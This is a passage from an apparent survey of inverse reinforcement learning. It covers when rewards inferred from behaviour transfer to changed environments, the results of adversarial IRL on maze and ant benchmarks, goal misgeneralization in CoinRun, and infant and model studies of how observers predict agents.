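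These are only two of the rewards that fit the original record. The mouse might get a bonus $b$ for using the left door, perhaps because it is in the habit of turning left, and find the food room worth only $2 - b$. All of these rewards predict the same behavior before the swap:

| Bonus for the left door | Worth of the food room | Probability of left before the swap | Probability of left after the swap |
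|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

Subtracting 2.13 from the reward for both doors turns the bonus of 2 into the log-policy reward. The observer can get any probability strictly between zero and one for the choice after the swap by choosing a suitable bonus. A good fit in the first maze therefore supports no particular prediction about the second.

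Once the mouse has chosen in the swapped maze often enough, though, the observer can calculate the bonus. The predicted probability of going left is $1/(1 + e^{2-2b})$, so a mouse that goes left on 27 percent of trials has a bonus of about 0.5. This mouse mostly wants the food but also has some habit of turning left, so neither the pure room reward nor the fitted policy describes it.

### Why one environment cannot guarantee transfer

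In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate prove that the problem arises for three kinds of planner: one that always takes a best action, one that applies the softmax formula to the values of optimal behavior, and one that earns a bonus for randomizing. An observer who knows the policy of any of the three in one environment cannot guarantee that the inferred reward has the right optimal policies under every other set of transition dynamics, or under every other discount factor.

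The proof for the dynamics uses rewards that depend on where an action actually leads. Suppose the left door jams on one push in ten. One reward scores 2 when the mouse gets through and 0 when the door jams. Another scores 1 when it gets through and 9 when the door jams. Both average 1.8 per push, so no record from this maze can distinguish them. If the door starts to jam on half of all pushes, the first average falls to 1 and the second rises to 5, so the second reward predicts that the mouse will like the door more than before. If the door never jams in the original maze, the observer can assign any score to a jam.

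For the discount factor, the proof uses potential shaping. The terms it adds to the reward cancel only if the planner discounts at the rate the observer assumed when inferring the reward. Skalse and Abate find this result surprising because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and it can be hard to determine afterward what rate an individual used.

By their strict standard, a reward fails if it gets the optimal policies even slightly wrong in some new environment, though they expect that small changes would usually cause small errors. They also allow any reward, and an observer who knows more about the reward can do better. For instance, if the mouse cares only about which room it is in, the bonus for the left door must be zero, and only the first row of the table remains.

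Rawat and Rust describe a theorem of this kind by Fu and colleagues (2018). If the true reward depends only on the state, and each action in a given state always leads to the same next state, adversarial IRL can in theory recover the reward up to a constant. The method learns a reward and a shaping term separately, then discards the shaping term. Rawat and Rust add that economists can seldom assume the reward depends only on the state, because people's actions usually have their own costs and benefits.

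Economists more often assume that they know the reward for one action in every state. Lee and colleagues (2026) did this for readers of serialized fiction, who can always stop reading. They set the reward for stopping to zero, which fixes the shaping term and lets them calculate the reward for reading on. Rawat and Rust warn that this kind of assumption is "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the model still fits the observed behavior perfectly, and the error appears only in predictions for a changed environment.

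### What a second environment adds

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that two environments can be enough to identify a reward up to an added constant. The observer knows the softmax policies of two individuals, or of one individual at two times, with the same reward but different transition dynamics or discount rates. If these differ in the right way, only one reward fits both policies, apart from the constant. The constant can't be identified because adding the same amount to every reward never changes a choice.

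*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a simple reading of the condition. In each environment, the observer can narrow the reward only to a set whose members differ by potential shaping. If one potential in the first environment and another in the second turn the true reward into the same wrong reward, that wrong reward fits the records from both environments. Cao and colleagues require that no pair of potentials does this, except constant ones.

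Checking every possible pair would be impractical, so Rolland and colleagues turned the condition into a calculation. Cao's first theorem gives one expression for the reward in each environment. Setting the two expressions equal gives a system of linear equations in which the unknowns are the values of all the states in both environments. With $|S|$ states, there are $2|S|$ unknowns, and one degree of freedom always remains because of the constant. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if

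$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\beta_1 T^1_{a_1} & I-\beta_2 T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\beta_1 T^1_{a_k} & I-\beta_2 T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix} = 2|S|-1.$$

Here $T^1_{a}$ and $T^2_{a}$ are the tables of transition probabilities for action $a$ in the first and second environments, $k$ is the number of actions and $I$ is the identity matrix. The rank is the number of independent equations. Rolland and colleagues extend the condition to three or more environments. They also warn that small errors in estimated transition probabilities can change the rank, and calculate how large a margin is needed for the conclusion to hold despite such errors.

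Even a dramatic change to the maze may not be enough. Suppose the mouse walks back to the junction after every visit to a room, and its discount factor is slightly below one. There are three states, so the rank must be 5, but the original and swapped mazes together give only 4. The observer knows how much better the food room is than the empty room, and how large the bonus for the left door is. But the mouse always alternates between the junction and a room, so neither record shows whether it would rather be at the junction than in a room. A third maze, in which the left door sometimes jams and keeps the mouse at the junction, supplies the missing equation.

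An observer may also be able to identify the reward by varying the discount factor instead of the maze, for example by watching a patient mouse and an impatient one that share a reward and live in the same maze. The test for whether this works is simpler, because it depends only on how the destinations of different actions differ.

The temperature, which measures the noise in the mouse's choices, sets the unit of these rewards. If a mouse goes left on 88 percent of trials, we can infer that the rooms' rewards differ by 2 units, but if it always takes the best door, we can infer only which room it prefers. Cao and colleagues note that for individuals who make no random errors, earlier work could identify rewards for states only up to a scale factor and an additive constant.

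Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of comparisons identifies the reward in an environment with an exogenous variable, which is a part of the state that changes regardless of what the individual does, such as the weather. A mouse may like rain, but because it can't control the weather, this preference never affects its behavior. The observer can therefore add any score for rain to the reward without changing any prediction. The missing information would matter only if the mouse could influence whether it rains.

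### Environments that look different but reveal little

The rank condition assumes that the observer knows each policy exactly. In practice, the observer sees only a limited number of choices and has to estimate the policies from them. Andreas Schlaginhaufen and Maryam Kamgarpour show in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward inferred from such estimates can transfer very poorly.

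In their example, an individual moves between two states and gets a reward of 1 in the second state and 0 in the first. In one environment, it lands in the first state with probability 0.75 whatever it does. In the other, the probability is 0.25, except that one action in the first state raises it very slightly. The two environments satisfy the rank condition, yet the opposite of the true reward, with −1 for the second state, fits the first record perfectly and the second almost perfectly.

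This is because the individual's actions barely affect where it goes, so it chooses almost at random however much it likes or dislikes the second state. Although where it ends up differs greatly between the environments, they reveal nearly the same information about its preferences.

The mistake becomes serious when the individual gains some control. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider a third environment, where the individual can choose to stay in the second state or leave. With their discount factor of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, the individual would stay about 66 percent of the time under the true reward, but 36 percent under the reversed reward.

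They replace the yes-or-no rank condition with a measure of degree. The shaping terms that one environment permits form a flat space, like a plane through the origin, and the angles between two such spaces measure how differently the two environments restrict the reward. The smallest angle is always zero because both spaces contain the constants. The next one, $\theta_2$, determines how well the reward transfers. If $\hat\varepsilon$ is the largest loss that either individual's observed behavior would incur under the inferred reward, then the loss from using that reward in any other environment is at most

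$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{c\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)},$$

where $c$ depends on the planner and on the size of the rewards. When the angle is small, halving it makes the bound about four times as large.

The bound can be far too large to be useful. For the softmax planner, it contains a factor that grows exponentially with how far ahead the individual looks. If rewards are at most 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and the temperature is 1, this factor alone is $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour say that the bound covers the worst case and that they do not know how much it could be improved.

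They also prove a guarantee for a single environment. If the new environment is similar enough to the old one, meaning that even the largest angle between their spaces is small, the inferred reward will do nearly as well as the true one. The guarantee depends on a limit to how much the candidate rewards can differ. Without that limit, a reward can fail even when two sets of dynamics are nearly alike. Suppose the left door in the original maze leads to the empty room on one trial in a hundred. With no bonus for the left door, the advantage of going left falls from 2 to 1.98. With a bonus of 1,000 and a food room worth −998, which fit the original record just as well, it rises to about 12. An observer who rules out such extreme rewards can trust predictions for small changes, but must justify the limit.

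### Predictions that do not need a unique reward

Many predictions are the same under every reward that fits, and Rolland and colleagues also give an exact condition for when this happens. Suppose the observer has records from two environments and wants to predict behavior in a third. Every reward that fits the first two gives the right policy in the third if and only if a record from the third would not narrow down the reward any further.

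The mouse that walks back to the junction meets this condition for some mazes. An observer who has seen it in the original and swapped mazes can predict what it will do if each door leads to the food with some new probability. The observer doesn't know how much the junction is worth to the mouse, but this doesn't matter because the mouse still always leaves it for a room. However, the observer cannot predict what the mouse will do if one door jams.

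Rolland and colleagues applied the condition to a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies for reasons outside its control. The firm's reward is not identifiable because productivity is exogenous. The rank was 552, and identification would have required 799. Even so, records from two environments with slightly variable productivity were enough to predict the firm's behavior when productivity was much more variable. When the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (output, remaining capital and investment), they could recover the weights exactly.

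Economists call a prediction about conditions that have not occurred a counterfactual. Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021), whose work Rawat and Rust cite, studied which counterfactuals an economist can work out without knowing the reward. They urged caution because many counterfactuals depend on the assumptions used to pick one reward, but they also found important classes of counterfactuals that don't.

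A simple case is a change to the environment that changes the reward by a known amount. Suppose the experimenter puts a mild irritant in the food room that lowers the mouse's reward there by 1. For any bonus $b$, the advantage of going left is now $b + (2 - b) - 1 = 1$, so every row of the table predicts left with probability 0.73. Even the log-policy reward gives this answer, although its predictions don't change when the dynamics do. The shaping terms still cancel because the doors lead to the same places as before.

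If the experimenter instead halves the worth of the food room, the rows give different predictions. The reward with no bonus predicts left with probability 0.73, while the log-policy reward assigns zero to the room, so its prediction stays at 0.88. The observer must know the food's worth to calculate half of it. An economist predicting the effect of a tax has the easier problem if the tax takes a known sum and the model already includes the value of money to the buyer.

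### Averaging over all compatible rewards

An observer with a record from only one environment may still have to act on some prediction. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) sorts the existing methods into three groups. Some pick any reward that fits the record, with no guarantee that it is the right one. Others minimize the loss under the worst reward that fits, which can make them too cautious and is hard to compute. The rest minimize the average loss over all the rewards that fit.

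Lazzati and Metelli prefer to average over the rewards that fit the behavior. They show that the observer can plan once with the average reward, or centroid, instead of planning for each reward separately, and get the same answer. But the set of fitting rewards is unbounded, so the observer must first decide which part of it to average over. They prove that the usual choice, letting every score range from −1 to 1, favors some policies over others before the observer has seen any behavior. They instead limit the values of states and the advantages of actions so that every policy gets the same weight.

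For an individual who earns a bonus for randomizing, the average of the fitting rewards is $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, up to scale and an added constant. Cao and colleagues proved that each fitting reward is the log-policy reward plus a shaping term that depends on the values of the states. The shaping terms average to zero if positive and negative values are equally likely. For an individual who always takes the best action, the average is 1 for the observed action and 0 for the others, which is the reward Armstrong and Mindermann used to show that any policy maximizes some reward.

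So this attempt at an impartial choice ends up choosing the reward that restates the policy. With a softmax planner, that reward predicts exactly the old behavior under any dynamics. Lazzati and Metelli instead use a planner that maximizes the total reward, so their predictions can differ somewhat from the old policy. In their simulations, though, the planner mostly repeated the individual's actions, even in a grid where the arrow actions moved the agent in the opposite direction.

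The result shows that a record from one environment contains no evidence that individuals will adapt, not that they fail to adapt. An observer who expects them to adapt therefore needs other grounds for expecting it. Treating positive and negative values as equally likely is also a substantive assumption, because it makes a mouse that dislikes food and loves the left door as plausible, before other evidence, as one that likes food. An observer who knows that mice eat has good reason to consider the second mouse more likely.

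### Choosing which environments to observe

The other response is to collect better evidence. Villin and colleagues consider an observer who can easily change the environment but finds demonstrations hard to obtain. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily change the weight of an object, but needs a skilled operator to show the robot how to handle it. The observer must choose, from a fixed list of environments, where to ask for the next demonstration.

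The observer first goes through the listed environments in turn until the estimate of the reward is reliable enough to guide the choice of environment. The observer then calculates how strongly behavior in each environment would respond to small changes in the reward, and compares this with how much earlier demonstrations have revealed about the same changes. The next demonstration takes place in the environment with the largest potential gain. An environment scores zero for any change in the reward that amounts to potential shaping there, because behavior would not respond to it.

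Suppose the observer has many records from the original maze. Another one would add little, but a record from the swapped maze would help the observer separate the food's worth from the bonus for the left door. Once the observer has records from both, the maze with the jamming door is the best one to record next, because it alone of the three can show what the junction is worth.

Villin and colleagues prove that, after the first phase, the largest loss across the listed environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate does not depend on the number of environments, although a longer list makes the first phase longer. In a simulation with 100 mazes, choosing mazes actively from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as going through them in turn did with 100. The two-phase method needed about 60 demonstrations to catch up with the purely active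 method, so the first phase may be longer than necessary.

The method often chose mazes in which the simulated individual could not reach any goal. The individual wanders at random in these mazes, which shows that it has no preference among the places it can reach. An experimenter who tested only mazes with a reachable reward would miss this evidence.

For environments outside the list, the guarantee has a second term, which covers the parts of the reward that no listed environment reveals. More data from the listed environments cannot reduce this term. For example, if no maze on the list ever keeps the mouse at the junction, the observer can collect a million trials and still not know what the mouse will do when a door jams.

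The guarantees also require that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the observer knows the temperature. If the individual doesn't plan as assumed, Villin and colleagues add an error term to the guarantees, proportional to how far its behavior falls short of optimal. An experimenter can choose mazes for a real mouse in the same way, but has to estimate the mouse's temperature and separately check whether it plans as assumed.

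## Simulated agents whose true reward is known

When an inferred reward fails to predict a real mouse's behavior, the observer can't tell whether the reward was wrong or the mouse had no reward to infer. Simulations rule out the second explanation because the experimenter writes the reward. The experimenter produces an "expert" that maximizes this reward, hides the reward from the inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, and then changes the environment. If the inferred reward fails to predict the expert's new behavior, the cause must be the inference or the planner.

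This works best in small environments, where the experimenter can calculate the optimal policy exactly. In larger ones, a learning algorithm trains a neural network by trial and error, and the network may score well for reasons the experimenter didn't intend.

### Adversarial IRL

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method for tasks that are too large to solve exactly. It trains a policy and a classifier against each other. The classifier learns to tell the policy's behavior from the expert's, and the policy learns to produce behavior that the classifier attributes to the expert. The classifier estimates the probability that a step from state $s$ to $s'$ came from the expert as

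$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{\exp f(s,a,s')}{\exp f(s,a,s') + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

Once the policy matches the expert, the classifier does no better than chance, so $D$ is one half and $f$ equals $\log \pi(a \mid s)$. This log-policy reward predicts that behavior never changes. Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ into a reward $g(s)$ and a shaping term $\beta h(s') - h(s)$, and kept only $g$, which cannot encode the expert's actions because it depends only on the state. The theorem that this method recovers the true reward also assumes that the true reward depends only on the state and that the dynamics are deterministic.

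"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" first tests its method in randomly generated environments with 16 states, 4 actions and a reward in one state. The method recovered the true reward when the learned reward term $g$ depended only on the state. When $g$ could also depend on the action, the method instead learned a shaped reward, which partly reflected the environment's original transition probabilities. After those probabilities were changed, a policy optimized for the shaped reward did only slightly better than a random policy.

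Two harder tasks became the standard transfer tests. In the first, a point moves through a small maze to a goal. The expert goes left around a wall, but in the test maze the only way around is to the right. In the second, a simulated four-legged "ant" has to run forward after its two front legs are shrunk and disabled. In both tasks, the researchers froze the inferred reward, trained a new policy on it in the changed environment and scored that policy by the true reward. For comparison, they moved a policy copied from the expert into the changed environment without retraining it.

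In the maze, only the state-only reward consistently produced a new policy that reached the goal, while the copied policy headed for the blocked path. On the disabled ant, the crawling policy trained on the inferred reward scored 130.3, compared with −58.8 for the copied policy and 315.5 for a policy trained on the true reward.

The restriction to states lowered imitation scores in the original environments. On a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, the state-only version scored 892 at imitating the expert, while the version that also used actions scored 1,839. Testing only in the original environments would have made the version that doesn't transfer look better.

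### Later attempts to repeat the result

Qureshi, Boots and Yip (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran both tasks again. The state-only reward again did much better than the unrestricted one, and again fell well short of the true reward on the ant:

| Training signal for the disabled ant | Fu and colleagues | Qureshi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 315.5 | 432.7 |
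| Inferred reward, states only | 130.3 | 175.5 |
| Inferred reward, states and actions | – | 46.1 |

The state-only reward reached 41 percent of the true reward's score in both experiments. Qureshi and colleagues attribute the gap to a penalty on large torques in the ant's true reward, which a state-only reward can't represent. Without that penalty, the new ant moved violently and sometimes flipped over. The best-known success of adversarial IRL therefore came from a task that violates the method's assumption that the true reward depends only on the state.

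The alternative method lets the reward depend on actions but bases the shaping term on empowerment, a measure of how much the robot can influence its next state. It scored 348.4 on the ant task. Since an observer cannot in general recover an action-dependent reward from one environment, its success may depend on how well empowerment suits these two tasks.

Other attempts went worse. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a version with a newer training algorithm that needs less interaction with the environment. Retraining on its inferred reward worked in the changed maze, though the results varied a lot between runs, and failed on the disabled ant. The paper suggests that the leg sizes Fu and colleagues chose may have made relearning easier. But the same training algorithm scored 1,089 on the disabled ant when given the true reward, so the body could run. That score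 is more than three times the 315.5 that Fu and colleagues got from the true reward, which shows how strongly these results depend on the training algorithm.

In *f-IRL*, Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) could not get adversarial IRL to work well, even after extensive tuning. On four simulated robots, adversarial IRL reached at most 19 percent of the expert's score in the original environment. Their own method, which adjusts the reward until the new policy visits the same states as the expert, scored 141.1 on the disabled ant, and an older method scored 145.5, both close to the original 130.3.

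Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026), in *ConTraIRL*, still call transfer unreliable when the new environment combines dynamics and a goal that the demonstrations never showed together. Their method learns separate representations of the two and recombines them. It outscored earlier methods on four simulated robots, but it needs labels for the dynamics, the goal and the stage of the task, and a few of the expert's states from the new environment. Those states help to fit the reward, so this test is easier than one in which the observer freezes the reward before the environment changes.

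### Rewards that fail to train a new agent

A learned reward can fail even when the environment stays the same. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) learned rewards from a simulated judge that repeatedly picked the better of two stretches of behavior. As is usual, the behavior came from a policy trained alongside the reward. The researchers then froze the reward and trained a new policy on it from scratch.

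On HalfCheetah, the researchers varied how much the first policy practiced. More practice improved the first policy but made the new policy worse. A well-practiced policy gives the judge mostly good behavior to compare, so the researchers suspect that the reward is poorly fitted to the clumsy movements a new policy starts with.

The problem is plainer in a second experiment, where an agent lives in two rooms joined by a doorway and its true reward is for staying in the inner room. Under the first policy, the agent rarely went outside, so the data hardly constrained the reward there, and the reward network sometimes assigned very high scores to outside states. Some new policies led the agent toward those states and earned almost no true reward. When the researchers averaged five separately trained reward networks, every new policy did at least as well as the first one.

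These rewards were learned from comparisons rather than by IRL, but comparisons usually carry more information about a reward than demonstrations do. Even training on the true reward may not produce a learned reward that works in a changed environment. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) trained a network on the true reward of every step an expert took. The network's predictions closely matched the true reward in the original environment, but in a changed environment they would have sent an agent to an object that destroys the goal.

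### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level, dodges monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. On those levels, a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for moving right fit the agents' behavior equally well.

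When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. So the agent's behavior did not follow the known reward. An IRL algorithm that inferred a reward for coins would have recovered exactly the reward the experimenters wrote, but it would have mispredicted the agent. A fitted policy of running right and jumping over obstacles would have predicted the agent's behavior well.

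Scoring such a prediction takes care because an agent running right often hits the coin by accident. In a repeat of the experiment in *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59 percent of levels, compared with 55.5 percent for a baseline agent. This small difference may only mean that the first agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Moving the coin had not shown whether the agent's goal was to reach the wall at the end of the level or to go right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, as expected if its goal was to go right. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so an observer who relied on those estimates would have predicted that the agent would stop there.

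Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it. In another replication, described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it wherever it was placed.

### Agents and devices

The coin agent could be pursuing the right-hand end as a goal, or just reacting to whatever is in front of it. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, offer a way to calculate which description is more probable. A "device" maps inputs directly to actions, as a fitted policy does. An "agent" plans toward a goal. The observer gives the two classes equal prior probability and applies Bayes' rule to the recorded behavior $y$:

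$$P(\text{agent} \mid y) = \frac{P(y \mid \text{agent})}{P(y \mid \text{agent}) + P(y \mid \text{device})}$$

Each likelihood is an average over a class of descriptions. In the example, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four balloons. The agent class contains four goals, one for each balloon, and allows occasional mistakes. The device class contains rules that choose a move from the previous move and the kind of cell in front. There are about $10^{14}$ deterministic rules of this kind, so the device class spreads its probability thinly. This gives the agent class an advantage when a goal explains the path.

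The table gives the negative logarithm of each likelihood, so a lower number means a better fit, and a difference of $d$ means odds of $e^d$ to one.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct path favors the agent description by about 940 to one, but this result depends on the assumed planner. When the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward another, the device description scored much better (64.5 against 92.1, where lower is better). After Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals, the agent description's score fell to 30.3, better than the device description's.

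All of these paths come from one environment, so the method shows which description fits them better, but not whether that description would still fit if the environment changed. Langosco and colleagues applied the method to policies in changed gridworlds. A policy that kept going to the goal's old position after the goal moved had a 99.99 percent probability of being an agent. A policy that memorized one route and got stuck when it started somewhere new had about a 7 percent probability of being one.

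An experimenter could also use the calculation as a cross-environment test by moving a wall partway through. The goal descriptions would predict that the agent plans a new route, and the device rules would predict that it keeps reacting to the cell in front. If the experimenter fixed the weights of all the descriptions before the change, the likelihoods of the later moves would measure how well each class predicts behavior in the changed environment.

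### Predicting how a network adapts

In *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network*, Chalk, Tkacik and Marre (2021) used an inferred reward to make predictions. They simulated eight neurons that received an input with two possible values. The reward was 1 if exactly two neurons fired for one value, or exactly six for the other, and 0 otherwise. Each neuron's firing probabilities maximized this reward minus a penalty for making its activity depend closely on its input and the other neurons.

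The researchers then inferred the reward from the network's activity, assuming only that it depended on the current activity and input. The inferred rewards clustered around two values, and the correct combinations had the higher one. This would have been hard to guess from the activity itself.

Next they changed how often each input occurred, or removed a neuron, and used the inferred reward to predict how the remaining neurons would respond after adapting. Inferring the reward from more data made these predictions more accurate. A policy fitted to the original activity would have predicted the old response curves, which differ from the adapted ones.

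But the simulated network adapted by the same optimization that the researchers used to predict it. The experiment therefore shows that the inference works if neurons adapt this way, but it doesn't test whether real neurons do. Chalk and colleagues note that nobody knows the true reward for real recordings, so the way to check an inferred reward is to predict responses under different conditions.

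### Training a new agent and predicting the old one

Most of the other experiments test whether an inferred reward can train a good new agent. Rawat and Rust attribute this to IRL researchers mainly wanting to train machines from demonstrations, whereas economists want to predict behavior under new conditions. Recent papers still evaluate rewards this way. Villin and colleagues present transfer as a way to predict how an expert would act in new circumstances, but they measure how much reward a new policy loses. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) evaluates its inferred rewards by how well new policies perform and by whether the rewards score good behavior above bad.

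A reward can pass such a test and still predict poorly. Suppose two equally short routes lead to the food, and the mouse always takes the left one. A new agent trained on a food reward might always take the right one. It would lose no reward, but its route would never match the mouse's.

With a softmax planner the two tests are closer together. If the score includes the bonus for randomizing, as it does for Villin and colleagues, the loss can be written as

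$$V^{*} - V^{\pi} = \sigma\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \beta^{t}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi^{*}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the new agent's policy, $\pi^{*}$ is the optimal policy for the true reward, and KL measures the mismatch between two sets of probabilities and is zero only if they are equal. A new agent that loses nothing therefore chooses actions with the same probabilities as $\pi^{*}$ in every state it reaches. It predicts the expert well only if the expert also follows $\pi^{*}$ in the new environment, which Villin and colleagues assume.

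The disabled ant experiment shows why that assumption matters. The original expert was a neural network that had finished learning, and Fu and colleagues compared the new policies with one trained on the true reward, not with that expert. Without further training, the expert would probably have failed in the disabled body much as the copied policy did. The copied policy would then have predicted the expert's behavior better, while the inferred reward would have better predicted what the expert would do after more training.

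## Experiments on how people predict other agents after a change

Researchers gave the simulated experts a reward to follow. Psychologists use similar scripted agents to study the people who watch them. They show people an animated shape or a cartoon predator, change its surroundings, and find out what the viewers expect it to do next. The results are evidence only about the viewers, because the experimenters decided in advance how the agents would move.

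In these experiments, people usually attribute a simple reward function to the agent, with a reward for reaching a certain object or place and a small penalty for each step.

### Infants and the missing obstacle

In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995) set a demanding standard for claiming that a baby attributes an intention to an agent. The baby must expect the agent to reach its goal in the most rational way in a new situation. Babies cannot say what they expect, so the researchers measured how long the babies looked at events. Infants who have lost interest in a series of similar events tend to look longer at a new one that surprises them.

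Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2005) describe an experiment with two groups of infants in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*. One group watched a colored circle jump over an obstacle to reach another object. The obstacle's size varied, and the circle always took nearly the shortest path over it. The second group watched the circle make the same jump with nothing in its way. Both groups then saw the obstacle standing off to the side, while the circle either jumped as before or went straight to the object.

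The infants who had seen the circle jump over an obstacle looked longer at the jump, even though it was the more familiar movement. The other group looked equally long at both paths. If the infants had relied on a policy that records only that the circle jumps, both groups should have expected another jump and looked longer at the straight path, but neither did.

A richer policy could still explain the first group's behavior. Because the obstacle's size varied, an infant could have learned that the circle rises as high as whatever stands in front of it. This rule contains no goal, but it also predicts a straight path once the obstacle is out of the way. According to *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009), Gergely's group proposed that infants relate an action to a goal and to physical constraints without attributing beliefs or desires to the agent.

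Younger infants seem to have similar expectations. The review *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* (2016) describes a study in which babies of 6 to 8 months watched someone reach for an object. They looked longer when the person moved other objects aside for no reason than when an arm bent around an obstacle in a way no real arm could. They apparently expected people to act efficiently more strongly than they expected arms to move realistically.

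Looking time, though, measures a reaction to something that has already happened, which is not quite a prediction. The experiments in *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* (2012) also recorded where infants looked before the outcome. An agent disappeared under a cover on its way to one of two objects, and the researchers noted where the infants expected it to come out. The two measures suggested different expectations, so a long look at the old path does not prove that the infant had foreseen the new one.

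### Infants and machines on the same tests

In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) tested 11-month-olds at home over Zoom. They used short animations from the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, which Gandhi, Stojnić and colleagues (2021) had designed to compare infants with computer models.

In one task, infants watch an agent repeatedly move around obstacles to an object. The obstacles then disappear or change, and the agent takes either an efficient path or its old one. Infants looked longer at the old path in a first experiment (24 infants, p = 0.016) and in a preregistered replication (47 infants, p = 0.008). These results reproduce Gergely's basic finding in a different setting and with a different kind of animation.

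Another task resembles moving the mouse's food to the other room. An agent repeatedly went to one of two objects, and the experimenters then swapped the objects' positions. Infants looked longer when the agent went to the old place, which now held the other object, than when it went to its usual object in the new place. The effect was weaker here, with p-values of 0.040 and 0.049 in the two experiments.

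Two other tasks in the replication showed no reliable effect. Infants were no less surprised to see the agent choose the other object when its usual one was out of reach than when it was within reach. They also did not clearly distinguish between an agent whose preference they had seen and a new agent. Infants at this age may expect efficient movement toward a goal without understanding everything else that a preference implies.

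In *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022), Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues used the same benchmark to compare an inverse-planning model with neural networks trained by behavioral cloning. Their model estimates which object each agent prefers and how efficiently it moves, and updates both estimates over eight example episodes. If an object is out of reach, the model removes it from the possible goals. The model counts a new episode as surprising if the agent's goal or efficiency seems to have changed, or if the movement was improbable.

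Each score below is the percentage of paired episodes in which a model rated the plausible ending above the implausible one. Random guessing would score 50. The infant results come from Stojnić and colleagues.

| What changes | 11-month-olds | Inverse planning | Two cloned policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, for an efficient agent | Surprised by the old path | 94.9 and 97.2 (two versions) | 92.8 to 99.1 |
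| Places of the two objects | Surprised by the other object | 99.7 | 26.3 and 48.3 |
| Which agent is acting | No reliable difference | 99.2 | 48.7 and 48.2 |
| Access to the usual object | No reliable difference | 99.7 | 76.9 and 81.6 |

The cloned policies handled changed obstacles about as well as inverse planning did. Their overall efficiency scores were lower (88.8 and 82.5, against 96.0), but nearly all of the difference came from episodes with an agent that had earlier moved inefficiently. A network can evidently learn how paths depend on walls without a built-in model of planning. The networks were much worse at inferring a particular agent's preferences from eight episodes. The score of 26.3 is well below chance, probably because that network predicted that the agent would return to the same place.

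The inverse-planning model gets nearly everything right, including the two tasks on which infants showed no effect, so it matches the benchmark's answers better than it matches 11-month-olds' responses. Its designers also gave it a description of how the benchmark's world works, which the networks had to learn. *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants and Video Transformers* (Hein and Diepold, 2022) found that a newer type of network came closer to the infants' responses than earlier ones did, although its errors still revealed weaknesses. All of these networks date from 2022 or earlier, so their failures are weak evidence about current models.

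### Averaging over possible goals

In 2005, Baker and colleagues turned the idea of inverse planning into a calculation that predicts what an observer will expect in a new environment. The observer considers a list of possible goals $g$. For each goal, a softmax planner gives the probability of every path in a given environment. Having seen a path $\xi$ in environment $w$, the observer updates the probability of each goal by Bayes' rule:

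$$P(g \mid \xi, w) \propto P(\xi \mid g, w)\,P(g)$$

The observer then plans again for each goal in the new environment $w'$ and averages the results:

$$P(\xi' \mid \xi, w, w') = \sum_{g} P(\xi' \mid g, w')\,P(g \mid \xi, w)$$

Here $\xi'$ is a possible path in the new environment. The observer never has to settle on one goal. If two goals remain plausible and imply different paths, the prediction is divided between them. (The full version also excludes goals that are impossible in either environment.)

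The list includes simple goals, such as reaching the cheese, and complex ones, such as passing through a particular spot on the way to the cheese. The prior probability $P(g)$ is higher for simple goals.

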